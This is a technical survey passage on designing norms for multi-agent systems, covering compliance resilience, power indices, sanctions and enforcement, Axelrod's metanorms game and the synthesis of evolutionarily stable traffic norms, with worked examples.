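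The example is a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC at the same time, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. The agents take turns. Basic rules, which are unbreakable in the model, stop them from taking things they don't need. The norm requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The designer wants every agent to have everything it needs again and again.

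A group of agents is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the others do. It is necessary if the objective fails whenever one of its members disobeys. The answers follow from who can block what:

- If *a* disobeys, it can hold the printer for ever and *b* never prints. If *b* disobeys, it can do the same to *a*. The group {*a*, *b*} is therefore necessary.
- The group {*a*, *b*} is not sufficient, because *c* and *d* can hold both scanners for ever, and *b* needs one.
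- The groups {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*} are both sufficient. One scanner may be lost to the agent that disobeys, but the other keeps circulating.

A designer who prefers a single number can use a norm's resilience, which Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) define in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* as the largest *k* such that the objective is still achieved when any *k* agents disobey. Resilience is 0 in the example because the objective fails if *a* or *b* alone disobeys, although it is still achieved if only *c* does.

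If *a* leaves the conference, nobody competes with *b* for the printer. The three remaining agents share two scanners, so any one of them can disobey without harm, and the resilience is 1. If all four agents are present and each needs only a PC, the resilience is 2, since two hoarders leave one PC for the others to share and three leave none. In all three versions, the resilience is one less than the number of units of the scarcest resource that agents compete for. Adding a second printer could therefore help the designer as much as improving the rule.

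Resilience is the number of violations a system can bear. It doesn't predict how many will occur, and it is independent of the Nash test. Suppose that each agent in the original example cares only about having what it needs again and again. If all agents comply, they all get this, so none gains by disobeying and the norm is a Nash implementation, yet one faulty program can ruin it. Now suppose instead that the agents who need only PCs would each rather keep one permanently. The norm still works with two hoarders, but all of these agents are tempted to hoard, and a third hoarder defeats the objective.

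These properties can be hard to check because an objective that holds when some agents comply may fail when more do. For example, the odd objective that *b* might never get what it needs holds if only *b* complies, since *a* may then hoard the printer, but fails once *a* and *c* comply too. So {*b*} is not sufficient, and in general a checker has to consider every larger group as well. Deciding sufficiency is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to verify but may be hard to find. For objectives that concern every path, extra obedience cannot make the objective fail, so one run of a model checker is enough to decide sufficiency.

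Designing for partial obedience is even harder. If the designer trusts only certain agents to obey, it must find a norm that works as long as those agents obey it, and this problem is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Ågotnes and colleagues also provide a logic for conditions that can't be expressed as a fixed group or number of obedient agents, for example that a plant will not overheat as long as one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works.

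*Playing with Norms* (Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) considers a class of systems in which the next state depends only on how many agents choose each action, not on which agents choose it. The paper attaches a game to each state that gives an agent a payoff of 1 for a lawful action and 0 for an unlawful one, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the lawful combinations of actions. Known algorithms for such games can then analyse partial compliance in time polynomial in the number of agents, provided that the numbers of states and actions stay fixed.

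The norms can also depend on what other agents are doing. In a jazz trio, for example, a norm might forbid a musician to play while another is idle. The trio obeys this norm if all three play or if all three stay idle, so both outcomes are equilibria. If the designer wants all three to play, the answer to E-Nash is yes, because some equilibrium achieves this, but the answer to A-Nash is no, because not every equilibrium does. The result also assumes that agents care only about the payment for obeying. Agents with their own goals would weigh those goals against the payment.

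### Whose obedience matters most

*c* and *d* matter to the conference norm, but less than *a* and *b* do. In *Power in Normative Systems* (2009), Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge measure such differences with power indices, which political scientists developed to compare the influence of voters. They treat a group whose obedience secures the objective like a winning majority.

The Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that an agent can turn into losing ones by leaving. The conference norm has three winning groups: {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} and all four agents together. Agents *a* and *b* are critical in all three. Agent *c* is critical only in {*a*, *b*, *c*} and agent *d* only in {*a*, *b*, *d*}, because when all four comply, either one can leave and the group still wins with the other. Agents *a* and *b* therefore have three each of the eight critical positions,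 and *c* and *d* have one each.

The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each agent's compliance secures the objective when the agents begin to comply one at a time, counting every possible order. Four agents have 24 orders. Agent *c* secures the objective only if *a* and *b* come before it and *d* after it, which happens in 2 orders. Agent *d* likewise secures it in 2, and *a* and *b* each secure it in 10.

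| Agent | Needs | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Printer and PC | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| *b* | Printer and scanner | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| *c* | Scanner and PC | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| *d* | Scanner | 1/8 | 1/12 |

Both indices rank the agents in the same order, but *a* is three times as important as *c* on one and five times as important on the other. Either way, a designer with a limited enforcement budget should spend it on *a* and *b*. If the designer regiments the norm for those two, either *c* or *d* can disobey without harm. When *a* leaves the conference, any two of the remaining three agents are sufficient, and each has a share of one third on both indices. Such an index measures the damage an agent could do, but not its motives. In the single-resource game, for example, where the objective is that both agents get the resource again and again, each has a share of one half and is also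 tempted to disobey.

Similar calculations can assign responsibility after something goes wrong. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik index, to divide responsibility for an outcome among agents. An agent that contributed nothing receives none.

Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, build responsibility into the law itself. In their example three factories each have to dump waste into a river on one day in every three, and the fish die if all of them choose the same day. A law that bans a different factory on each day protects the fish if everybody obeys. A much smaller law bans only factory *a*, and only on day 1. All three factories may then still lawfully dump on day 2 and kill the fish, but somebody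 is always answerable:

- If the fish die on day 1, *a* has broken the law.
- If they die on day 2 or day 3, *b* and *c* are both responsible, because either could have prevented it by dumping on day 1, when *a* may not.

Without a law, no factory has a day that is safe whatever the others do, so no factory is responsible in this sense. The smaller law leaves the factories more freedom to coordinate. Finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard, although approximation algorithms exist. Shi and Naumov do not model the factories' incentives, and *b* has a reason to choose the safe day only if being held responsible leaves it worse off.

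## Sanctions that make obedience an equilibrium

In the resource game of Ågotnes and colleagues, utilities were ranks, so the designer had no amounts to subtract a fine from. Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, penalise such agents with sanctions that make a fact true or false after a violation. If an agent cares about that fact, the sanction moves it to a different place on its list of goals, and it may do better to obey.

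### Fines as facts

The system is a concurrent game in which each state consists of the facts that are true there, such as *parked*. Each combination of actions has a precondition and an effect on these facts. The designer adds two kinds of rule:

- A counts-as rule marks certain states as violations. For example, a state in which a car occupies a space and its driver has not paid counts as a parking violation.
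- A sanction rule changes the facts after a violation. For example, a parking violation makes *fine50* true, which means that the driver has to pay a fine of 50 euros.

Each agent has a ranked list of temporal logic formulas, each with a number. Its utility is the number next to the first formula on the list that the run makes true. The last formula is one that every run satisfies, and it is worth 0. A driver's list might look like this:

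| Formula | Meaning | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| **F** *parked* ∧ **G** ¬*paid* ∧ **G** ¬*fine50* | The driver parks, never pays and never gets a fine | 3 |
| **F** *parked* ∧ **G** ¬*fine50* | The driver parks and never gets a fine | 2 |
| **F** *parked* | The driver parks | 1 |
| true | Anything | 0 |

Without the rules, the driver gets 3 by parking without paying and 2 by paying. With the rules, parking without paying makes *fine50* true, so the top two formulas fail and the driver gets 1. Paying still gives the driver 2, so it is now the better choice. The designer has not subtracted anything from the payoffs, so the argument also works if the numbers only rank the outcomes.

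The fine would have no effect on a driver whose list did not mention *fine50*, and Bulling and Dastani suggest this as a way to model agents that are insensitive to sanctions. They also note that, because rules and preferences draw on the same facts, a designer can steer the agents almost at will, for instance with a sanction that makes it false that a driver arrived on time. A real authority has no such power, so they propose limiting the facts that a sanction may change.

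Rules of the same form can also block actions. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, describes a library whose rules label the late return of a book as a violation. An ordinary label triggers a sanction rule that adds a fine to the resulting state, while a special label prevents the action from taking effect, which is called regimentation.

A sanction is therefore a norm that works through payoffs. Like a prohibition, it marks certain behaviour as a violation, and like a tax, it influences agents only through what they stand to gain. A tax attaches a price without calling anything a violation. (A later case covers taxes and their budgets in infinite games.)

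### An example with two coins

The designer may not know what the agents want, so Bulling and Dastani define the objective as a function from each combination of preferences the agents might have to a formula that the run should satisfy. A set of rules implements the objective in Nash equilibrium if, for every such combination, every Nash equilibrium of the game under those rules leads to a run that satisfies that combination's formula.

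This is the A-Nash question, asked once for each combination, and the answer is again trivially yes if no equilibrium exists. The Nash implementations of Ågotnes and colleagues need only meet a weaker condition, that universal compliance is one equilibrium, possibly among many.

In the paper's running example, two agents each show heads or tails. The coins determine two facts, *m*₁ and *m*₂. Both agents then wait for one round and start again. If both show heads, neither fact is true, and if both show tails, only *m*₁ is true. If they show different sides, both facts are true. The designer's objective is that *m*₁ and *m*₂ are never true together, so the agents should show the same side. An agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, and two combinations of goals are possible:

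- **Combination A.** Agent 1 wants both facts to be true together at some point. Agent 2 wants *m*₂ to be true at some point.
- **Combination B.** Agent 1 wants *m*₁ never to be true. Agent 2 wants at least one of the facts to be true at some point, but never both together.

The rules say that a state with both facts counts as a violation, and that the sanction makes *m*₁ false. The payoffs before and after are as follows, with agent 1's first:

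| Agents 1 and 2 show | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Heads, tails | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Tails, heads | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Tails, tails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Before the sanction, the only equilibria under combination A are the two profiles in which the agents show different sides, and both of these break the objective. Under combination B, both matching profiles are equilibria, but so is "heads, tails", because neither agent gains by switching alone. After the sanction, only the matching profiles are equilibria under either combination, so the rules implement the objective. (The published payoffs for B after the sanction differ from those that the definitions give, but the equilibria are the same.)

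The −1 comes from how the model applies the rules. It first changes every violating state, then rebuilds the game from the original action descriptions. If the agents choose different sides, they should reach a state in which both facts are true, but that state no longer exists, so the two actions fail in combination. Every agent gets −1 for any strategy profile that includes such a failure.

The example is therefore closer to regimentation than the word "sanction" suggests. No remaining state contains both facts, so the objective holds on every possible run, whether or not the agents are in equilibrium. Read strictly, the same definition would also block unpaid parking, because it removes the state "parked, unpaid and not fined".

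The parking calculation above assumes the more natural order of events described in *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011). A program monitors the agents' actions, determines their effects and then imposes any sanctions. A sanction can also make new actions available, because it changes the facts and may satisfy a precondition that failed before. For example, a driver can appeal against a fine only after getting one.

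### The cost of checking every equilibrium

Computing how a set of rules changes the game takes polynomial time, but the rest of the problem is hard because there are so many strategies. A strategy in this model depends only on the current state, yet the number of strategies still doubles with every state in which an agent has two possible actions. In the compliance game of Ågotnes and colleagues, each agent had only two strategies.

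Verifying that a set of rules implements an objective is Π₂ᵖ-complete, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and one above NP. To show that the rules fail, a checker has to find a strategy profile that breaks the objective and then confirm that no agent gains by deviating from it. Deciding whether suitable rules exist is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level higher. Under such rules, every strategy profile either produces a run that meets the objective or leaves some agent with a profitable deviation.

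The proofs use logical formulas with alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all". In the verification problem, an equilibrium that breaks the objective exists exactly when some values of one block of variables make the formula true for all values of the other. To prove that finding rules is harder, Bulling and Dastani let the choice of rules fix the values of a third block. In *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), they report the same two levels and note that related problems are about as hard. They also provide a programming language for environments with norms, so a designer can analyse the program that will run.

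### One game tree, five changes

Grossi and colleagues compare the methods of implementing a norm by treating each as a change to the same game tree. In the example, a robot arm faces block *a*, with block *b* on top of it and block *c* beside them. The arm can move *b* onto *c*, which is lawful and has a payoff of 0, or lift *a* with *b* still on top, which is a violation and has a payoff of 1, so in the unmodified game it chooses the violation.

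Regimentation removes the forbidden move from the game tree, so the arm can make only the lawful one. A more flexible version lets the arm try a move and checks the result afterwards, which Grossi and colleagues call a retarded precondition. For example, the system might accept the lift if the blocks above *a* stay in order and undo it if they do not. This helps when an action has uncertain effects. To regiment a rule against throwing a six without a later check, a designer would have to forbid throwing the die at all, whereas with the check the system needs to cancel only the sixes.

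Perfect enforcement leaves every branch of the game tree in place and changes the payoffs at the ends, as the fine and the subsidy did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The designer gives a lawful outcome a higher payoff than any violation, for example by swapping the payoffs of 0 and 1.

Another change adds a move for an enforcer after the arm's move. The enforcer either punishes the arm, which leaves it with 0, or rewards it, which leaves it with 1. New norms tell the enforcer to punish violations and reward lawful moves. The designer can regiment these norms too, by cutting the branches on which the enforcer neglects its duty, or pay the enforcer 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it. In the second case, the payoffs are as follows, with the arm's first:

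| | Enforcer does its duty | Enforcer does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Arm obeys | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Arm violates | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In this table, the only Nash equilibrium is for the arm to obey and the enforcer to do its duty. But in the full tree the enforcer has other plans, such as punishing the arm whatever it does. If the enforcer follows that plan and the arm violates, the result is also a Nash equilibrium, because the arm gets 0 either way and the enforcer gets 1 for punishing a real violation. A designer can rule this out by assuming subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires a plan to be the best choice at every point of the tree, including points that play never reaches. The plan fails this condition because the enforcer would lose 1 by punishing a lawful move.

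Somebody still has to pay the enforcer, which brings back the regress of enforcers from the opening discussion. Grossi and colleagues mention a proposal by Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre to end this regress by letting enforcers control one another, on the assumption that they do not cooperate. That assumption matters for stability, because enforcers who all prefer to neglect their duties could agree to overlook each other's neglect.

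Finally, the designer can keep the enforcement and change the norm. If moving *b* also becomes a violation, the enforcer's existing duty to punish violations covers it. A library does this when it shortens its loan period but keeps its system of fines.

### When a fine deters

Bulling and Dastani's rules detect every violation, and perfect enforcement penalises every one, but real monitors miss some. Suppose a violation brings an agent a gain *g*, the monitor detects it with probability *p*, and the fine is *f*. If the agent cares about its average payoff, violating is worth *g* − *pf* more than obeying, so the fine deters it only if *g* < *pf*.

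In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. A fine of 3 is enough if the monitor catches every defection, but with a detection probability of 0.5 it costs a defector only 1.5 on average. The fine has to rise as detection becomes less likely:

| Probability of detection | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 200 |

Grossi and colleagues observe that an agent that has already incurred a very large fine may have no reason left to obey. If the fine for one violation takes everything an agent has, the threat of another fine can't deter it.

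Monitors also fine obedient agents by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, an obedient agent loses *qf* on average, and the condition becomes *g* < (*p* − *q*)*f*. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma must exceed 20. Both agents then cooperate, but mistaken fines reduce each agent's payoff by at least 8 a round on average, from 3 to −5 or less. They would be better off without the norm, when both would defect and get 1 each. A better monitor would help them more than a heavier fine, because it widens the gap between *p* and *q*.

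Even a monitor that sees every action cannot detect violations of some norms, because it sees only the run so far. Alechina and colleagues describe monitors that report a norm as satisfied if every continuation of the run satisfies it, violated if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. The norm "Return the book eventually" is never reported as violated, since the reader may always return it later, so a fine for breaking it would never fall due. With a deadline of two weeks, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the deadline passes.

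Human agents act on the perceived probability of a penalty, which may differ from the actual one. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* (2024), on speeding in Finland, points to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. Drivers may therefore overestimate the chance of a penalty after a widely reported case and underestimate it when they have heard of none.

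### Punishment by peers

A system without a central authority has to leave punishment to the agents. They may be good at deciding how heavy it should be. Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez, in *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars*, compared four policies against fast driving in an experiment, and the most effective one let the drivers set the level of punishment. Carrying out a punishment is harder to leave to peers if the punisher loses something by it, because each agent would rather somebody else did it.

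Robert Axelrod studied this problem in 1986 with the norms game. In each round, each of 20 agents has one opportunity to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others sees the defection with probability *S*. This probability varies at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows it before deciding whether to defect. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

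An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random changes.

If all the others always punish, a defector can expect 19*S* punishments, which lower its payoff by 171*S*. Defection is then worthwhile only if *S* is below 3/171, or about 1.8%, so the threat is more than sufficient. But a punisher bears the whole loss from punishing, while everyone benefits from the deterrence. Agents that leave the punishing to others tend to do better and multiply, after which boldness becomes advantageous too.

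Axelrod concluded that the norm should collapse, although he had only five runs of 100 generations, with three different outcomes. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, confirmed his conclusion with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. An agent that sees a defection and does not punish it may be punished itself, which again lowers the target's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. Each of the 18 other agents notices the failure to punish with the same probability *S*, and an agent's vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment. The norm against defection became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

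When Galan and Izquierdo repeated the experiment, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but in runs of a million generations it usually collapsed. They also showed that the starting conditions do not affect the long-run probabilities.

The cause is that once agents have become cautious, the remaining defections are ones that hardly anybody sees. An agent that ignores such a defection avoids losing 2, and if everyone else is fully vengeful it risks 18 × 9 × *S* = 162*S* in punishment. Ignoring the defection is therefore the better choice if *S* is below 1/81, or about 1.2%, even before counting what a vengeful agent loses by punishing others who look away. Forgiving agents gain an advantage, and as they spread, looking away becomes safer for everyone, until boldness is advantageous again. When there are no defections, vengefulness does not affect payoffs, so it can also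 drift downwards by chance.

Galan and Izquierdo then varied Axelrod's assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Punishment for looking away, and its cost, divided by 10 | It collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Rate of random changes cut from 0.01 to 0.001 | It collapsed much sooner than with Axelrod's rate |
| Agents compete in random pairs to leave copies | It collapsed quickly, in nearly every run |
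| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost every run |

They consider the milder punishment more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about the lateness. In Axelrod's version, an agent could lose up to 3,078 in one round for failing to punish, while it could gain 3 by defecting.

The larger gain keeps vengefulness high, which is surprising because, by the deterrence condition, a greater temptation should make a norm harder to enforce. This happens because the larger gain makes agents slightly bolder, so some of their defections are easier to see, and agents that ignore these defections are caught more often. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) also examines norm collapse over long runs, with decentralised computer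 systems in mind.

Even the favourable case depends on a single trait governing both kinds of punishment. If the two could vary separately, an agent could punish defectors, and so avoid punishment itself, without punishing agents that leave defectors unpunished. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last under those conditions, because agents that follow it without sacrificing payoff to enforce it would gain an advantage over those that do.

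## A simulated road junction: norms that survive competition

In Axelrod's simulations, agents copied whatever had worked best, and the norm against defecting disappeared once agents did better without it. A designer can use the same process to choose norms, by letting candidates compete in a simulation and keeping those that no agent gains by dropping. This approach grew out of research on how conventions arise when nobody imposes them.

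### Conventions that nobody chose

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, describe a problem that a law fixed in advance cannot solve. After robots have worked in a factory for five years, new parts arrive that need one of two attachments. Either attachment will do, but two robots that use different ones face a costly conversion. The attachments did not exist when the designer built the robots, so the designer could only have given the robots a general rule for learning from experience.

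In each iteration of the model, two of *n* agents meet at random and play a game with two actions. If they choose the same action, each gets 1, and if not, each gets −1. An agent switches to the other action if that action has earned it more in total than its current one over the last *m* iterations. In this game, this means copying the action that the agent has met most often.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that if agents have a long enough memory, the probability that they all make the same choice approaches 1 over time, and that once they do, no agent switches. Agreement takes at least on the order of *n* log *n* iterations, because every agent must take part in at least one meeting. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 meetings on average for everyone to have taken part. In simulations, agents that remembered the last 3*n* iterations all agreed within 3*n* log *n* iterations, or about 1,400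 for 100 agents. A longer memory slowed agreement, because agents were still counting choices that others had since abandoned.

The theorem also covers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets −3. All agents eventually cooperate, although this is not a Nash equilibrium. The −2 payoff pushes defectors who meet each other towards cooperating. Once everybody cooperates, every agent gets 1 at each meeting and has no reason under the rule to switch, because agents compare the past payoffs of their actions and never work out what they could get by defecting now.

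Cooperation took so long to emerge in simulations that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider the rule useless for most practical purposes in this game. The theorem also requires mutual defection to have a negative payoff, so it does not apply to the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, where that payoff is positive.

### What evolutionary stability requires

Evolutionary game theory assumes instead that agents imitate others who do better. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, a few agents that try something else do worse. Let ρ(*s*, *t*) be the payoff of an agent that plays *s* against one that plays *t*. Then *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *t*, one of these conditions holds:

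- ρ(*s*, *s*) > ρ(*t*, *s*), so newcomers do worse against the majority.
- ρ(*s*, *s*) = ρ(*t*, *s*) and ρ(*s*, *t*) > ρ(*t*, *t*), so newcomers do equally well against the majority but worse against each other.

If everybody plays an evolutionarily stable strategy, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma can't be evolutionarily stable, since mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Defection is evolutionarily stable because newcomers who cooperate do worse than the defectors around them.

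Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, apply this idea to norms. Their main example is a junction where two cars approach at right angles, one on the left and one on the right. A car gets 1 if it goes without colliding, 0.7 if it stops without colliding, and 0 if it collides. Suppose that all cars give way to the right, so the car on the left stops. If a single car follows a different norm and is equally often on either side, it gets:

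| The car's norm | When on the left | When on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Give way to the left | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

No other norm does as well, so "give way to the right" is evolutionarily stable, and "give way to the left" is too, by symmetry. "Always give way" is not stable, because a car among drivers who always give way could raise its average from 0.7 to 0.85 by giving way on one side only.

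Real traffic involves many such situations, and each needs its own norm. Morales and colleagues call a normative system evolutionarily stable if all agents have adopted it and each of its norms is evolutionarily stable in the situation it governs.

### From collisions to norms

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, present a program, SENSE, that searches for such a system before the real agents start to run. The designer supplies a simulator, the agents' preferences and a way to recognise conflicts, but no list of situations. The cars start without norms, and the program repeats these steps:

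1. **Detect a conflict.** The program monitors the simulation until cars collide.
2. **Model it as a game.** It goes back one time step and records what each car in the collision could see. Each car becomes a role in the game, and the payoffs remain open.
3. **Create candidate norms.** If both cars collided by going forward, the candidates forbid "go" to neither role, to the left car, to the right car or to both.
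4. **Distribute them.** Each of the four norms goes to a quarter of the cars.
5. **Estimate payoffs.** The program records the rewards whenever cars play the game, and averages them for each combination of norms.
6. **Spread the better norms.** Norms that do better than average get a larger share of the next population, and the others get a smaller one. The program then clears its record of rewards and starts a new round.

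The program stops when, in every game, one norm has reached all the cars and has stayed there for 100 rounds.

The payoffs have to come from play because the games affect one another. A car that gives way at the junction may avoid the crossing car but be hit by the car behind. The car behind cannot see the crossing car, so it plays a separate game with one role, in which it either keeps its distance or drives on. Giving way is therefore worth more when more cars keep their distance, and the two norms tend to spread together.

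An earlier program by some of the same researchers detects conflicts in the same way, but it stops searching once its norms work well enough. Agents might later find norms that serve them better and abandon the first ones. Competition between all the candidate norms is meant to prevent this.

### One round of competition

Suppose that 60% of cars give way to the right and 40% to the left (these shares are invented), with the rewards given above and no cars behind them.

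A car that gives way to the right stops when it is on the left, so it always gets 0.7 there. When it is on the right, it goes, which is safe only if the other car also gives way to the right, so it gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. Its fitness, meaning its average payoff over both roles, is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. By the same calculation, a car that gives way to the left has a fitness of (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55.

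The average fitness of the population is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.61. To get a norm's new share, the program multiplies its old share by its fitness and divides by this average:

| Norm | Old share | Fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 60% | 0.65 | 0.6 × 0.65/0.61 ≈ 63.9% |
| Give way to the left | 40% | 0.55 | 0.4 × 0.55/0.61 ≈ 36.1% |

After another round, about 69% give way to the right. The norm that starts with a majority wins, although neither is inherently better.

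This calculation uses the standard definition of fitness. Morales and colleagues' formula also multiplies each payoff by the share of the car's own norm. This extra factor makes no difference in their worked example, where two norms have equal shares, but otherwise it gives the more common norm an extra advantage. In the example above, it would raise the share of "give way to the right" to 73% instead of 64% in one round.

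### Which norms won

The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with two crossing roads. A car could see one cell to its left, one to its right and two ahead. In each time step it could move forward one cell, accelerate by two or stop. Safe acceleration earned a reward of 0.35, and the other rewards were as given above. Each round lasted 200 time steps.

Morales and colleagues ran the program 1,000 times. Every run converged, after 54 rounds on average. The program detected 89 games, because it counted a situation as new whenever the cars saw something different around them. The games were of four types:

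| Situation | Games | Norm that won |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars meet at a clear junction | 17 | Give way to the right (49%) or to the left (51%) |
| A car follows another that may stop | 25 | Stop |
| Two cars meet at a blocked junction | 7 | Both stop |
| A car is behind another in a jam, or directly behind a collision | 40 | Stop |

The article reports different results for cars that follow another car. "Stop" won every time in the main experiment, but at most 91% of the time in a second experiment with the same rewards, where the final norms prevented up to 93% of collisions. The lower win rate is easier to explain, because the car in front does not always stop. A driver who keeps going therefore often gets 1 instead of 0.7, and some populations settle on taking the risk.

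The second experiment varied the reward for stopping safely and kept the reward for accelerating at half that amount. Going safely still earned 1 and colliding 0, so when the reward for stopping is lower, a driver loses more by waiting, relative to the loss from a collision.

| Reward for stopping | Average rounds to converge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | The norms prevent no collisions |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 269 to 185 | They prevent up to 82% |
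| 0.7 to 0.8 | About 54 | They prevent up to 93% |
| 1 | 237 | They prevent all collisions, but the cars never move |

If the reward for stopping is 0, a driver loses nothing by risking a collision, so no norm against going forward becomes established. If the reward is 1, a driver who always gives way gets the maximum whatever the others do, while any other norm carries some risk as long as drivers disagree. All the drivers therefore adopt "always give way" and wait at the junction forever.

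A further 1,000 runs used different drivers, who preferred accelerating to stopping as they approached the junction and became cautious only when they reached it. A car that gave way was likely to be hit from behind, so "give way" no longer won. The winning norms instead had the car on one side accelerate and clear the junction first. This was the car on the left in half of the runs and the car on the right in the other half. The winning norms did not prohibit drivers further back from going forward. A designer who considered the junction in isolation would have chosen "give way", which fails among these drivers.

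### How much disturbance the norms withstand

To test stability, Morales and colleagues started each of 100 runs with 100 cars that all had the same winning normative system. In each of 400 rounds, the program picked 10 cars and replaced about a tenth of each car's norms with random alternatives. All 100 runs ended with every car back on the original system, even though cars with altered systems were sometimes in the majority.

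The test is easier to pass than that sounds. If a tenth of the cars change a tenth of their norms, only about 1% of cars change their norm for any particular game in a round. An altered car also keeps most of the original norms, so the original norm could still be the most common one in each game even when most cars had been altered. Morales and colleagues point out that at least half of the cars would have to switch to replace "give way to the right" with "give way to the left". Random changes never came close to that. If the program uses the formula as printed, the test is easier still, because a rare norm may then fail to spread even when cars that follow it do better.

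Evolutionary stability therefore does not protect a norm against a large group that switches together. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two agents get 2 each if both choose *A*, 1 each if both choose *B*, and 0 if they differ. If everybody chooses *B*, a few agents that try *A* mostly meet *B* and get 0, so *B* is evolutionarily stable. But *A* gives a higher average payoff once more than a third of the population uses it, and if all agents switched together, each would be guaranteed 2. Universal *B* is therefore outside the core, but it can last indefinitely because a small group would lose by switching first.

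The junction also has inefficient outcomes. One is the standstill, which does not strictly meet the definition of stability because a car that gives way on only one side would do equally well. Another can arise if no candidate norm treats left and right differently. Morales and colleagues find that the population then settles into a stable mix of cars that never give way and cars that always do. They report an even split, but with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the two kinds do equally well when 30% never give way. Every car then averages 0.7, compared with 0.85 under a rule that favours one side. Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, likewise found that learning agents develop conventions for resolving conflicts, but that the conventions' stability and efficiency depend on the agents' payoffs.

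The method also selects norms only by how they affect the agents that follow them. If the designer wants to prevent collisions but the drivers do not mind them, the method will not find a norm that does so. Morales and colleagues propose adding sanctions for such cases, which would change the payoffs on which the norms compete.

### When the members or their values change

The guarantee assumes that the agents' preferences stay the same. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite. They study systems of people, organisations and the software agents that act for them. They call it value-norm equilibrium when a system's norms agree with its members' values, so that members can obey the norms and act on their values at the same time.

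A value-norm equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium because its definition does not mention what a member would gain by deviating. If a member hates a norm but obeys it for fear of a fine, the outcome could be a Nash equilibrium but not a value-norm equilibrium. Ajmeri and colleagues note that existing measures of compliance do not distinguish such a member from one who agrees with the norm.

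Ajmeri and colleagues expect any such equilibrium to be temporary. Members join and leave, their values shift, and new technology or regulation can make a norm obsolete, as when a vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic that justified it. The organisation can then revise its norms, and members can reconsider their values. They propose looking for two tipping points, one where changing values force a revision of the norms and one where norms permanently change members' values. Their paper is a research agenda and includes no experiment or formal model of these tipping points.

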